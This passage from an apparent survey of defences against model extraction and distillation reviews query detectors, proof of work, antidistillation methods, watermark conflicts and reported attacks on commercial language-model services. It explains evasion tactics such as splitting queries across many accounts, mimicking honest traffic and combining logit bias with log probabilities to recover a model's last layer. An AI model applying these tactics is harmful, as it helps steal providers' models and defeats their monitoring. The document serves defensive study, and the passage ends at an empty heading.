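Antidistillation sampling, by Savani and colleagues, changes how the teacher picks tokens as it generates text. A language model gives each possible next token a probability and then draws one. The method alters this draw to make the text harder for a student to learn from, and the owner can adjust the strength of the change. DOGe (defensive output generation), by Li and colleagues, trains the teacher's final layer further so that everything the model generates resists distillation. The owner can't adjust DOGe's strength without training the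 layer again. According to Ma and colleagues, DOGe's text is sometimes unnatural, and antidistillation sampling often produces incoherent text at settings strong enough to work.

In Trace Rewriting, a second language model rewrites the teacher's finished reasoning, with instructions to keep the answer correct and the text coherent but to make the text worse training material. Ma and colleagues automated the search for good instructions. One model generates several, and the researchers use each of them to rewrite a set of answers, train small students on the results, and measure how much accuracy the students lose. They then give the model these scores, and it generates new instructions. Ma and colleagues also tried calculating changes to the text directly from their effect on a stand-in student, but these changes may not work on a student that differs from the stand-in.

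The best instructions reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved. More capable students lost more accuracy, perhaps because they were better at learning the damaged reasoning.

These results conflict with a conclusion in *DistillGuard*. Because paraphrasing had failed, Jiang suggested that any rewriting that preserves an answer's meaning also preserves its value for training. The two experiments used different models and tests, but their results most likely differ because the rewriting had different aims. Jiang's paraphraser only varied the wording, whereas Ma and colleagues chose instructions by how much they harmed student models.

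Trace Rewriting looks like the most promising of these methods, but there are some obvious ways an attacker could try to get around it. They could discard the rewritten reasoning and keep the correct answers, or have another model solve the problems again with those answers as a guide. They could also mix in answers from other companies' models, a case Ma and colleagues exclude by assuming a single teacher. Cross-attack benchmarks have begun to test workarounds like these.

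### Looking for suspicious queries

PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, measures the distance from each new query a client sends to the nearest earlier one. It assumes that an honest client's distances follow a normal distribution, and it raises an alarm if the Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard statistical test, indicates that they do not. This catches attackers who make new queries by slightly changing old ones, because many of the distances are then unusually small.

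Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* that PRADA misses attacks that use only natural images. It also fails on text. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) applied it to queries to language services in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, and it flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, which is no better than chance.

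Their own detector compares batches of queries. It converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar queries get similar lists. It then takes a window of 1,500 incoming queries and a batch of past honest ones, and calculates the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, between them:

MMD² = (average similarity within the window) + (average similarity within the honest batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

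If both sets come from the same kind of traffic, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the averages are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the result is 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.3. Liu and colleagues set the alarm threshold by comparing batches of honest queries with one another and taking the value that 95% of these comparisons stay below, so the detector needs no examples of attacks.

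They tested it on 14 combinations of attack and honest traffic. It raised a false alarm on 0.3% of honest windows and caught every window in which at least a quarter of the queries came from an attacker. It caught 93.7% of windows when the attacker's share was 10%, and 59.0% when it was 5%. In a test on five of the combinations, detection at a 5% share fell from 74.4% to 1.2% when the window shrank from 1,500 queries to 100.

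Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker who deliberately picked queries that resembled honest ones. Detection at a 5% share fell from 84% to 70%, but the surrogate's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 67.4%. At shares of 10% or more, the detector still flagged every window.

More seriously, the detector depends on a clean record of honest traffic. When 1% of the supposedly honest queries came from an attacker, detection at a 5% share roughly halved. When 5% did, the detector raised false alarms on 62.7% of honest windows.

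Real traffic is also more varied than the collections in these tests. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested an MMD detector on real chatbot conversations. The threshold was meant to produce false alarms in 1% of weeks, but the detector raised them in 11.6% of weeks.

### Quotas and proof of work

A quota limits everyone, so it does not depend on detecting an attack. How much it helps depends on how many queries the attack needs. At 1,000 queries a day, the image-generating attack on MISLEADER, which used 20 million, would take 55 years. The 50,000 queries used against ModelGuard would take 50 days, and the 10,000 prompts in DistillGuard would take ten. A quota strict enough to stop the last of these would also block many paying customers.

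Proof of work makes the client do some computation for each answer. Dziedzic and colleagues use a puzzle called HashCash. The service sends the client a string of characters, and the client must find an ending that makes the hash of the whole string start with a certain number of zeros. A hash function turns any text into a random-looking string of bits, so the client can find such an ending only by trial and error. With k zeros it takes 2^k attempts on average, so 20 zeros take about a million attempts and each further zero doubles the work. The service can check a solution with a single calculation.

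Every client solves puzzles, but the difficulty depends on how much the client seems to have learned. To estimate this, the owner trains 50 or 250 models on separate parts of the training data and has them vote on each query. The answer reveals little about the data if nearly all the models agree, and more if they are split. The service adds up these estimates for each client and compares the total with that of a typical honest client after the same number of queries. The puzzle time grows as 1.0075^x, where x is the gap between the two totals, so a gap of 100 multiplies the time by about 2 and a gap of 1,000 by about 1,760.

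Dziedzic and colleagues summarise the effect as up to 100 times more work for attackers and up to twice as much for honest users. Their detailed timings vary more widely:

| Client | Model | Queries | Time before | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | Handwritten digits | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 84 seconds | – |
| Attacker with unrelated images | Handwritten digits | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 5.9 hours | 98.7% |
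| Attacker with unrelated images | Ten kinds of object | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 87.8% |
| Attacker with generated images | Ten kinds of object | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |
| Attacker with suitable images | Ten kinds of object | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |

Copying the digit classifier with unrelated images took almost 290 times as much work, but still under six hours on a computer. A day's work is also little for an 87.8% copy of the object classifier. The attacker in the last row, who had images of the kind the model was built for, waited only an extra half minute and got the best copy of that model. Dziedzic and colleagues acknowledge how valuable such images are, though not every attacker can collect them.

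The scheme also assumes that honest queries resemble the training data, so a hospital whose scanner produces slightly unusual images might have to solve the same puzzles as an attacker. However, proof of work leaves every answer unchanged for customers who need exact scores, which none of the altered-answer defences can guarantee.

### Splitting queries between accounts

Quotas, PRADA and this form of proof of work all track each account separately, so an attacker can weaken them by using several accounts. Split across 100 accounts, DistillGuard's 10,000 queries come to 100 each, which is well within a quota of 1,000 a day and no more than an ordinary customer might send.

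Splitting queries across accounts is especially effective against puzzles whose solving time grows exponentially. If one account would reach a gap of 1,000, its puzzles would take 1,760 times the base time. If ten accounts share the queries evenly, each has a gap of about 100, and its puzzles take about twice the base time. Dziedzic and colleagues propose setting the puzzle difficulty for each query separately, whichever account sends it, but they leave testing this to future work.

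Khilar found that per-account monitoring rarely detects accounts that work together. The study added 50 cooperating accounts to about a million messages from real chatbot users. Together these accounts sent about 1,640 queries a week, or roughly 33 each, which is in line with honest users. When they collected answers to a standard set of mathematics problems, monitors that looked at one account at a time caught them in at most 1% of weeks.

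Monitoring all the accounts together worked much better. Khilar's detectors summarise the topics that each account asks about and search for a group whose interests differ from everyone else's in the same way. They then compare the most coordinated group they find with those from past weeks. Khilar fixed the detectors' design before running them on 17 weeks of data that had not been used to develop it. The detectors caught the mathematics campaign in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. When the campaign's accounts mixed in ordinary questions, one detector still caught them in 50% to 96% of weeks, but the others never did.

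Some campaigns evaded every detector, but the answers they collected were less useful for training. Khilar trained a small language model on the answers that each campaign would have collected. After 3,000 queries, the plain mathematics campaign had raised the model's score on a school mathematics test by 10.4 points. The best of the hidden campaigns raised it by 4.4 points, since many of its queries taught the model nothing useful. These gains are only a rough guide because they come from one small model and a test with 400 problems.

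The larger difficulty is that honest users coordinate too. A class may ask about the same homework, and a company may test a model from several accounts at once. In Khilar's data, honest testers working from ten accounts set off the detectors about as often as attackers did. This is hard to fix because limiting false alarms also limits how often a detector can catch attackers. Suppose a group of honest users who behave exactly like the attacker's accounts appears in a share π of weeks. If the detector may raise a false alarm in at most a share α of weeks, it can catch the attacker at most α/π of the time. For example, if such a group appears one week in ten and the service tolerates false alarms in 1% of weeks, the detector can catch at most 10% of campaigns.

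The cooperating accounts also made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts in the main tests. On a large commercial service they would be a tiny fraction, and at shares of 2.5% or less Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable. For now, this kind of monitoring is more useful for finding further accounts once other evidence has linked some of them. When Khilar assumed that the service had already linked 30% of the cooperating accounts, for instance through payment details, the method found nearly all the rest, but it used thresholds and a campaign size that a real service would not know in advance.

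### What a small false-positive rate means at scale

A filter that seems accurate can still block many legitimate requests, because they vastly outnumber malicious ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million legitimate requests a day and its filter has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The filter will block 10,000 of them each day. If attackers send another 10,000 requests and the filter stops 90% of them, it blocks 9,000 malicious requests, so more than half of the blocked requests are legitimate. If attackers send only 1,000, it blocks 900 of them, and 92% of the blocked requests are legitimate.

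The harm also depends on what the service does after blocking a request. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 100,000 customers who send 100 each, and mistakes fall on requests at random. The chance that a given customer has at least one request blocked is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. About 9,500 customers a day would be inconvenienced if they only had to try again, but if a blocked request meant losing the account, the service would ban about 9,500 honest customers on the first day.

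Published false-positive rates are hard to compare because studies measure them over different units. Liu and colleagues report a rate of 0.3% for windows of 1,500 queries. Ten million requests a day would fill about 6,700 such windows, so the detector would raise about 20 false alarms a day, which a small team could investigate. Another detector in their tests was better at catching attackers with a 5% share of the traffic (70.5% against 59.0%), but its false-positive rate of 14.2% would mean about 950 false alarms a day. The 20 false alarms would still cover 30,000 honest requests, so automatically blocking whole windows would do more damage than the filter with the 0.1% rate.

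## Tests of several defences together

A service can run a hardened model, screen its queries and return only hard labels, but nearly all the evidence about these three defences comes from experiments that test one at a time. Together they might stop attacks that each would miss alone. They might also all stop the same attacks, in which case three defences would protect no better than one, or one defence might undo another.

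### Training, detection and altered answers in one system

Chakraborty, Ahamed and colleagues (2025), in *RADEP*, combined several defences for image classifiers and attacked the whole system. The owner first trains the model on adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool a model. Some extraction attacks send such images as queries because they lie close to the boundary between two classes. Once the model is in service, RADEP gives each query a suspicion score:

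S = α₁(1 − P) + α₂H + α₃(1 − M) + α₄σ

Here P is the highest probability in the answer, M is the gap between the two highest, and H is the entropy, which is large when the probabilities are spread out. σ is the model's uncertainty, estimated for example by running it several times with random neurons switched off. The owner sets the four weights α. A second check looks for queries that arrive unusually fast or vary unusually little.

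The service then adds random noise to the answer at one of three strengths, depending on the score, and may change the label. The owner also plants triggers, which are chosen inputs with preset answers, to recognise a copy later.

A high score means that the model's prediction is uncertain, which also happens when honest customers send difficult images. The photograph with probabilities of 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for horse has P = 0.67 and M = 0.43. A clearer photograph with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would have P = 0.98 and M = 0.97, so it would get a much lower score and its customer would receive a less noisy answer.

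Chakraborty and colleagues ran three existing attacks on four classifiers, with 10,000 to 100,000 queries each. One attack makes new queries by slightly changing a few real images, another sends adversarial examples and fine-tunes a ready-made model on the answers, and the third sends images from a different collection. RADEP lowered the copied model's accuracy in every case, by 4 to 26 percentage points.

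The study did not test the effect of removing each component, but it includes results for adversarial training alone against the first attack. Adversarial training alone lowered the copy's accuracy by an average of 1.6 points, compared with 14.8 for the whole system. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from detection and altered answers. It is unclear how much each of these two contributed, or whether they would have worked as well on a model without adversarial training.

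The results do show how RADEP combines with hard labels, because Chakraborty and colleagues ran every attack both with scores and with labels only. Averaged over the three attacks and four classifiers, the copies had these accuracies:

| What the service returned | Without RADEP | With RADEP |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 73.7% | 60.2% |
| Only the label | 70.4% | 53.4% |

Hiding the scores lowered the attacker's result by about 3 points and RADEP lowered it by about 13, but together they lowered it by 20, more than the sum of their separate effects. One likely reason is that noisy scores still contain some information about the right class even when a wrong class comes first, whereas a wrong label contains much less. But that explanation would mean that RADEP returns wrong labels, and Chakraborty and colleagues do not report how accurate the service was for honest users.

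They give no false-positive rate either. Their detector labelled between 72.5% and 95.9% of queries correctly, depending on the attack and the classifier. At the low end it mislabelled more than one query in four, and some of those queries may have come from honest users. Detecting and altering a query took between 15 and 60 milliseconds.

RADEP's tests do not support the paper's claim that it is resilient to adaptive attackers. The tests assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture, which favours the attacker, but none of the three attacks responds to the defences. An attacker who knew how RADEP works could choose images that the model is likely to classify with high confidence and send them slowly. The published algorithm also draws new noise for every query, so the attacker could repeat queries and average the answers.

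Chakraborty and colleagues compared copies made under RADEP with copies made under single defences, which does not show whether RADEP is a good way to combine several. They did compare RADEP's detector with that of AMAO, an earlier framework that also protects a model from training through to deployment, and RADEP's was 2 to 4 points more accurate.

### The same attacks against different defences

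*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, from October 2026, covers six attacks and ten defences on language models. The researchers tested one defence at a time, each acting on the queries, the answers or the finished copy. The benchmark therefore cannot show how defences work in combination, but because several of them faced the same attacks, it does show whether they fail against the same ones.

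Three of the six attacks were tested against the antidistillation methods, and two of those were also tested against the query detectors. Each attacker could send 1,000 queries to a victim model with 72 billion parameters and trained a surrogate with 7 billion. In SeqKD, the attacker trains the surrogate directly on the victim's answers to existing questions, most of them real chatbot messages. SODA uses the same questions and answers but trains the surrogate to prefer the victim's answers to its own. QEDKS starts from three questions and generates the rest from templates and from the victim's earlier answers.

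| Defence | What the figures measure | SeqKD | SODA | QEDKS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | Change in the copy's accuracy, in points | −0.8 | +0.6 | −3.5 |
| DOGe | Change in the copy's accuracy, in points | −1.1 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Trace Rewriting | Change in the copy's accuracy, in points | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| MMD detector | Batches of attack queries flagged | 0% | – | 100% |
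| SEAT | Batches of attack queries flagged | 5% | – | 100% |
| PRADA | Batches of attack queries flagged | 5% | – | 0% |

A service that used both the MMD detector and antidistillation sampling would still be vulnerable to SeqKD and SODA. The sampling clearly hurt only QEDKS, and the detector already caught all of that attack. SeqKD passed the detector every time and lost less than one point to the sampling. SODA sends the same queries as SeqKD, so the detector would miss it too, and the sampling made its copy slightly better.

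Only a joint test could confirm this, because one defence can change the input to the other. QEDKS generates about half its queries as follow-ups to the victim's answers. If the service alters those answers, the follow-ups also change and may become easier or harder to detect.

Antidistillation methods may still be useful despite their small effects on accuracy. In a test with another pair of models, the copy made with SeqKD scored 60.7% after 100 queries, 61.1% after 1,000 and 60.5% after 10,000. If the extra answers taught the copy almost nothing that the test measured, a defence had little measurable learning to prevent. Ma and colleagues found much larger effects for Trace Rewriting when student models learned from written reasoning, whereas four-fifths of the benchmark's questions were general chatbot requests.

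The detection figures also come from a small test. Each batch held 50 queries, and Liu and colleagues had found that their MMD detector needs far larger windows to detect a small share of attack traffic. The test for false alarms used only four benign batches. PRADA flagged one, a false-positive rate of 25%. The other two detectors flagged none, which is only weak evidence that they rarely raise false alarms.

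### Marks that do not reach the copy

The benchmark also covers provenance methods, in which the owner watermarks the answers and later looks for the watermark in a model trained on them. One of these, Radioactivity, gives a p-value, the chance of seeing a signal at least as strong in a model that had not learned from watermarked text.

For SeqKD, the p-value was 0.32 with marked answers and 0.36 with unmarked ones, so the test found no convincing signal in either copy. For QEDKS, it was about 0.00000003 in both cases, so an owner relying on the test would have found very strong evidence of a mark even in the copy trained on unmarked answers.

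A second method, DuFFin, needs no mark. It measures how often a suspect model's answers to 508 multiple-choice questions match the victim's. The researchers compared three copies with four models that had not learned from the victim's answers. In 10 of the 12 pairings, the model that was not a copy matched the victim more often than the copy did.

Attackers can try to remove a mark by rewriting the answers before training on them, but they had little to gain here because SeqKD's p-value with Radioactivity was already 0.31, too high to prove copying. Paraphrasing the marked answers raised the p-value to 0.53 and lowered the copy's accuracy from 58.1% to 56.1%. Translating them into French and back raised the p-value to 0.80 and lowered accuracy to 48.6%.

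If a service marks its answers and then passes them through Trace Rewriting, the rewriting may weaken the mark just as an attacker's paraphrasing would. Marking the answers after rewriting would avoid this, but the mark might then interfere with wording chosen to make distillation harder. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* does not cover either order.

### Conflicts during training

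In *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Szyller and Asokan (2022) trained more than 1,000 image classifiers to measure what happens when an owner trains one model with two protections. They combined three ways of proving ownership with two kinds of protective training.

The first ownership method is a watermark made of 100 trigger images with unusual labels, which the model has to memorise. In the second, radioactive data, the owner slightly alters a tenth of the training images. A model trained on the altered images makes smaller errors on them than on the originals, and the owner tests for that difference. The third, dataset inference, adds nothing to the model and checks whether two models separate their classes in similar ways.

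One kind of protective training was adversarial training, as in RADEP. The other was differentially private training, which limits how far any single example can change the model and adds noise to each update. The results for watermarks and radioactive data were:

| Measure | Protection | Handwritten digits | Clothing | Ten kinds of object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers recognised | Watermark alone | 97% | 99% | 97% |
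| | With private training | 36% | 30% | 12% |
| | With adversarial training | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Adversarial examples classified correctly | Adversarial training alone | 95% | 69% | 82% |
| | With a watermark | 88% | 51% | 65% |
| Radioactive signal (0.01 or more is enough) | Radioactive data alone | 0.284 | 0.191 | 0.202 |
| | With private training | 0.091 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| | With adversarial training | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.003 |

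Private training conflicts with watermarking, because a watermark works only if the model memorises a few odd images, and private training prevents that. The signal from radioactive data survived private training, probably because the changed images all push the model in the same direction and no single image matters much. Adversarial training removed this signal by replacing every training image with an altered one.

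The watermark survived adversarial training but made that training less effective. An owner who checked only the watermark would have thought that the combination worked. Szyller and Asokan suspect that the watermark's randomly labelled trigger images make it easier to find small input changes that fool the model.

Szyller and Asokan count a fall of more than 30 points in trigger recognition as a conflict, and by that standard private training conflicted with all three watermarks. Two of them could still serve an owner who only needs evidence of ownership. Szyller and Asokan also give a formula for the chance that an unrelated model would recognise as many triggers by luck. With ten classes, such a model should get about 10 of the 100 right. The chance of getting 36 right is about three in a trillion, and the chance of getting 30 right is about one in 40 million, so the digit and clothing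 watermarks would still be strong evidence. The chance of getting 12 right is about 30%, so the third watermark is useless as evidence. Private training had also cut that classifier's ordinary accuracy from 92% to 38%, leaving little reason to steal it. The trigger counts are for the owner's own model, and a copy might contain a weaker mark.

Szyller and Asokan looked for ways around the conflicts. Relaxing the settings of one protection did not help the other enough. Training on the triggers separately, without the privacy limits, restored trigger recognition to 97%, 99% and 67%, but it is debatable whether the model still has its privacy guarantee. The same approach did little for adversarial training.

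Dataset inference did not conflict with either kind of training. However, it can lead to false accusations against developers whose training data merely resembles the owner's, so Szyller and Asokan advise against using it unless the owner's data is unique.

These results raise a question about RADEP, which uses adversarial training and planted triggers in the same model. Chakraborty and colleagues list watermark accuracy among their main measures but publish no figures for it, and they do not report how the triggers affected the adversarial training. Since the adversarial training did so little to prevent copying, an owner who mainly wants the triggers might do better without it.

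### Predicting a conflict before building the system

Testing every combination of defences soon becomes impractical. Ten defences make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and most defences have settings to adjust. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) presents Def\Con, a method that uses a few questions to predict whether two defences will conflict.

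Suppose the owner applies defence A and then defence B. Def\Con predicts a conflict if both act at the same stage (before, during or after training) and B changes the whole model or all the training data, because B will then probably overwrite A. If B changes only a few examples or answers, or nothing at all, the pair should be compatible.

If A and B act at different stages, the owner asks whether A relies on a weakness in the model. A trigger-based watermark does, because it is a backdoor that the owner has planted. Def\Con predicts a conflict if B removes that kind of weakness, and otherwise predicts that the two are compatible.

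Fine-tuning on clean data is a standard way to remove backdoors that an attacker has planted. When Duddu and colleagues applied it to a watermarked clothing classifier, trigger recognition fell from 99.9% to 10%, as Def\Con had predicted.

Def\Con correctly predicted whether defences would conflict in seven of eight combinations that other researchers had already tested. It wrongly predicted that radioactive data and private training would conflict. Duddu and colleagues had used earlier work of this kind when designing the method, so their own tests of 30 new combinations, 27 of which Def\Con predicted correctly, are better evidence.

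Def\Con recognised all 22 compatible pairs, but it made the dangerous error of judging three of the eight conflicting pairs compatible. The average of its success rates on the two groups was 81%, which rose to 86% when adjusting the settings of one misjudged pair made it compatible. The simpler rule that defences conflict only if they act at the same stage scored 36%. One of the two pairs still misjudged was adversarial training followed by pruning, which removes parts of a model to disable backdoors. On face images, pruning cut the share of adversarial examples that the model classified correctly from 37% to zero.

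Def\Con can also predict a conflict correctly but for the wrong reason. It predicts that a trigger watermark will conflict with adversarial training because the training should weaken the watermark. Szyller and Asokan found that the two do conflict, but that the adversarial training became less effective, not the watermark. An owner who followed Def\Con's reasoning would test the watermark, find it intact and perhaps conclude that there was no conflict.

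Def\Con checks combinations of three or more defences pair by pair. Duddu and colleagues tested five groups of three that had passed this check and concluded that such groups can work. Two of the five have identical published results on clothing images, which looks like a copying mistake, so the evidence is weak. Checking pairs could also miss a problem that arises only when all three defences are present.

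The Def\Con tests did not include rounding, query detectors or side-channel countermeasures. Def\Con checks whether one defence cancels another's changes, but not what information each defence needs to work. A query screen changes nothing in the model, so adding one to an encrypted service would pass the check, even though the screen could not read the encrypted queries.

### When encryption hides the queries from the screen

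This conflict arises in HE-OFT, a system by Kanpak and colleagues from October 2026 that lets several organisations build a classifier together without any of them seeing the result. Each organisation trains its own version of the final layer on its own data, encrypts it and uploads it. The server combines the uploads into a shared layer that nobody decrypts.

To classify an input, a client runs a public model on its own computer, encrypts the model's 768 output numbers, and sends them to the server. The server applies the shared layer and finds the class with the highest score while the data stays encrypted. A group of clients then converts the result so that only the client that made the request can read the label.

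The server cannot read an encrypted value or base a decision on it, which rules out most of the interaction limits that researchers have tested. PRADA, the MMD detector and the proof-of-work scheme of Dziedzic and colleagues all depend on the content of queries, and RADEP needs the model's probabilities. The server in HE-OFT has access to neither. It can identify the client behind each query and count that client's queries, so it can set a query allowance or charge a flat price, but it cannot charge more for a suspicious query. Protection against copying therefore depends on the allowance and on returning only the label.

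The server can still detect when a client sends exactly the same encrypted message twice, a simple check that Kanpak and colleagues consider essential. Without it, a client working with a dishonest server could repeat one query about 500,000 times, average out the fresh random noise in the answers and recover the secret decryption key. Encrypting the query again each time defeats the averaging, but it also prevents the check from recognising the repeats, so the check cannot replace a screen that looks for extraction.

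In principle, the server could run a detector under encryption and ask the clients to decrypt only the alarm. HE-OFT already uses a similar step to choose between two versions of the classifier, decrypting only the choice. With five clients and 100 classes, that step takes 1,000 encrypted comparisons and 17.5 minutes, which is acceptable once but too slow to repeat for every batch of queries. Kanpak and colleagues did not try an encrypted detector.

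Even without one, the service is slow, taking between 443 and 1,713 seconds per answer on one processor core. Kanpak and colleagues project that a graphics processor would reduce this to between 56 and 255 seconds, with 13.5 MiB of traffic per query. The classifier's accuracy is 61% to 79%, depending on the task, which is 85% to 96% of the accuracy of a comparable model that the organisations shared openly.

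The delay also limits attackers. Copying a four-class layer with 90% fidelity would require three to five queries for each of its 3,072 parameters, or about 9,200 to 15,400 queries in total. If the server answers one query at a time, at 56 seconds each, this would take about six to ten days. Proof of work also slows attackers, but it makes them do the computing, whereas here the server does most of it and honest clients wait just as long for each answer.

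Nine cheating organisations with 1,000 queries each could pool almost enough for that copy, so the allowance has to be strict. In the formal description of HE-OFT, the allowance never renews, so an honest organisation would get only 1,000 classifications. A larger allowance would be more useful but would make copying easier, and the server cannot give more queries only to clients who behave well.

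### Whether anyone has attacked a complete stack

None of these five works tests attacks on a system that combines hardening, side-channel countermeasures, restricted answers and query limits. RADEP comes closest, with a specially trained model, a query detector and altered answers, but its attackers did not adapt to the defences or measure any hardware. Duddu and colleagues found no earlier work that combined more than two defences, although their survey did not cover query detectors or include AMAO. According to *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, researchers still generally evaluate each family of defences in isolation. Someone may have tested all four defences together elsewhere, but any figure for their combined strength is probably an estimate based on separate experiments.

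A full test would be large but possible. Four defences that can each be on or off give 16 configurations. For each one, an attacker who knows the configuration would have to try training on the model's answers, solving for its parameters and measuring the hardware, which makes 48 attacks.

Researchers could leave out some of these tests, such as masking against a client who only trains on answers. Testing is most needed where two defences affect the same thing. For example, rounding and similar neurons both affect the slopes that a cryptanalytic attacker measures, while altered answers and query screening both affect an attacker who uses each answer to choose the next question.

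Defences may also affect each other through response times. Szyller and Asokan mention that Jin and colleagues broke differentially private systems by measuring how long they took to respond. Similarly, if a service takes extra time to alter its answers to suspicious queries, an attacker could use the delay to identify those queries, discard the altered answers and learn to avoid the detector.

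## Reports from deployed services

In the best-documented extraction from a commercial service, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two OpenAI language models for less than $20 (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). They had OpenAI's permission and used the interface it sold to ordinary customers.

### How the last layer leaked

A language model writes one token at a time. Before choosing a token, it condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, called the hidden state. The last layer, or projection layer, multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W to get one logit for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than h. The first LLaMA models had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and an h between 4,096 and 8,192.

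The logits therefore can't vary freely. If a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden state of only two numbers, each of its five logits is a fixed mixture of those two numbers. The logits for any prompt are then a combination of the logits for two unrelated prompts. An attacker learns the size of the hidden state by counting how many sets of logits it takes before new sets become combinations of old ones.

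In practice, rounding errors blur the pattern, so the attacker uses singular value decomposition, which splits a table of answers into independent directions and ranks them by size. The sizes drop sharply after the last real direction. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with 2,048 hidden numbers, slightly more than 2,048 answers were enough to show the drop. The same calculation gives the weights of the last layer, W, but only as W·G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix. A last layer of W·G would produce the same answers as W if the model's hidden numbers were multiplied by the inverse of G, so the attacker cannot distinguish the two by querying the model.

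OpenAI's service returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, rather than all the logits. It also let clients set a logit bias, a number that the service adds to a chosen token's logit. Developers use this to steer a model towards or away from particular words.

Together, these features revealed every logit, although each seems harmless on its own. A log probability is the logit minus a term that is the same for all tokens, so two tokens' log probabilities differ by the same amount as their logits. The attacker could give four tokens a large bias to push them into the top five, then compare them with the fifth, a reference token that was the most likely before the bias was applied. If a token with a bias of 10 had a log probability 2 higher than the reference token's, its true logit was 8 lower.

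At four tokens per query, a vocabulary of 100,000 (about the size of GPT-4's) takes 25,000 queries for one prompt, and recovering the layer takes at least h prompts. But the queries were very short, which kept the cost down:

| OpenAI model | Hidden numbers | Cost of finding that number | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
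| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that the sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two GPT-3.5 sizes. A single layer is far from a working copy of a model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layer before it. But nobody had previously recovered precise weights from a deployed language model of this kind.

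### Closing the leak

All the attacks in the paper need the logit bias, so removing it would stop them, but some developers rely on it to control a model's output. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would still serve some of those developers and reveal much less.

Carlini and colleagues also considered letting users set a bias or see log probabilities, but not both in the same query. An attacker could still infer the logits by adjusting the biases until a different token comes out on top. This would only raise the cost of the attack about tenfold, from $12 to around $120 for babbage's last layer. Adding noise to the logits could prevent the attack but would make the answers less useful. Another option is to pad the last layer with fake dimensions, which would mislead an attacker about the model's size. The researchers made GPT-2 Small, which has 768 hidden dimensions, look as if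 it had 1,024.

A limit on biased queries per prompt has two drawbacks. The limit must not depend on the true size of the hidden state, or it would reveal that size. The service would also have to keep a shared record of all users' queries to stop an attacker from dividing the work among several accounts, which is a privacy risk.

After the researchers reported the problem, OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. In 2023, OpenAI had already removed a related combination of features that let clients see log probabilities for the tokens in their own prompts. Any company that offers both logit bias and log probabilities can check its service by setting a bias and seeing whether the log probabilities change.

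The large providers now put much of their effort into protecting reasoning traces, the steps a model writes before its final answer. Anthropic returns Claude's traces to programmers in encrypted form. OpenAI leaves them out of the final answer. Google's Gemini used to show its reasoning and now hides it, according to the Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* The article also questions how much the distillation campaigns of 2026 achieved.

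### Sixteen million exchanges and 24,000 accounts

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The three campaigns mostly targeted Claude's abilities in reasoning, programming and using software tools.

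Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account. A limit of 1,000 queries a day would not have affected the average account even if it had sent them all in one day. Spread over four weeks, they would have come to about 24 a day, which is unremarkable for a programmer. To cut the total by 90% with a quota alone, Anthropic would have had to limit each account to about 67 exchanges over its lifetime.

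Moonshot sent more exchanges per account than the average. It used hundreds of accounts, so each must have sent thousands of exchanges, and a strict monthly quota might have slowed it down. But an attacker can respond to a lower quota by opening more accounts. Anthropic found one proxy network, a business that resells access to AI models, running more than 20,000 accounts at once. At 1,000 queries a day each, these accounts could send 20 million queries a day. That is more than the three campaigns sent in total, and enough for the attack on ada's last layer, which needed up to 20 million.

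How much a quota helps therefore depends on how hard it is to open an account. If a fraudulent account costs $5 to set up (an invented figure), 24,000 of them cost $120,000, and halving the quota would at most double that total. Anthropic responded by tightening its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which attackers had exploited most often. Banning accounts has a similar weakness, because the proxy networks replaced banned accounts with new ones.

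Anthropic found the campaigns by looking at many accounts together. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, though each request looked harmless by itself. Khilar's group detectors worked much better when they started from clues like these. The proxy network made detection harder by mixing distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

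Anthropic released a new Claude model while it was still watching the MiniMax campaign. Within 24 hours, MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model. A provider that adds a defence a few weeks after releasing a model may therefore miss the period when attackers most want it.

### How much the counts prove

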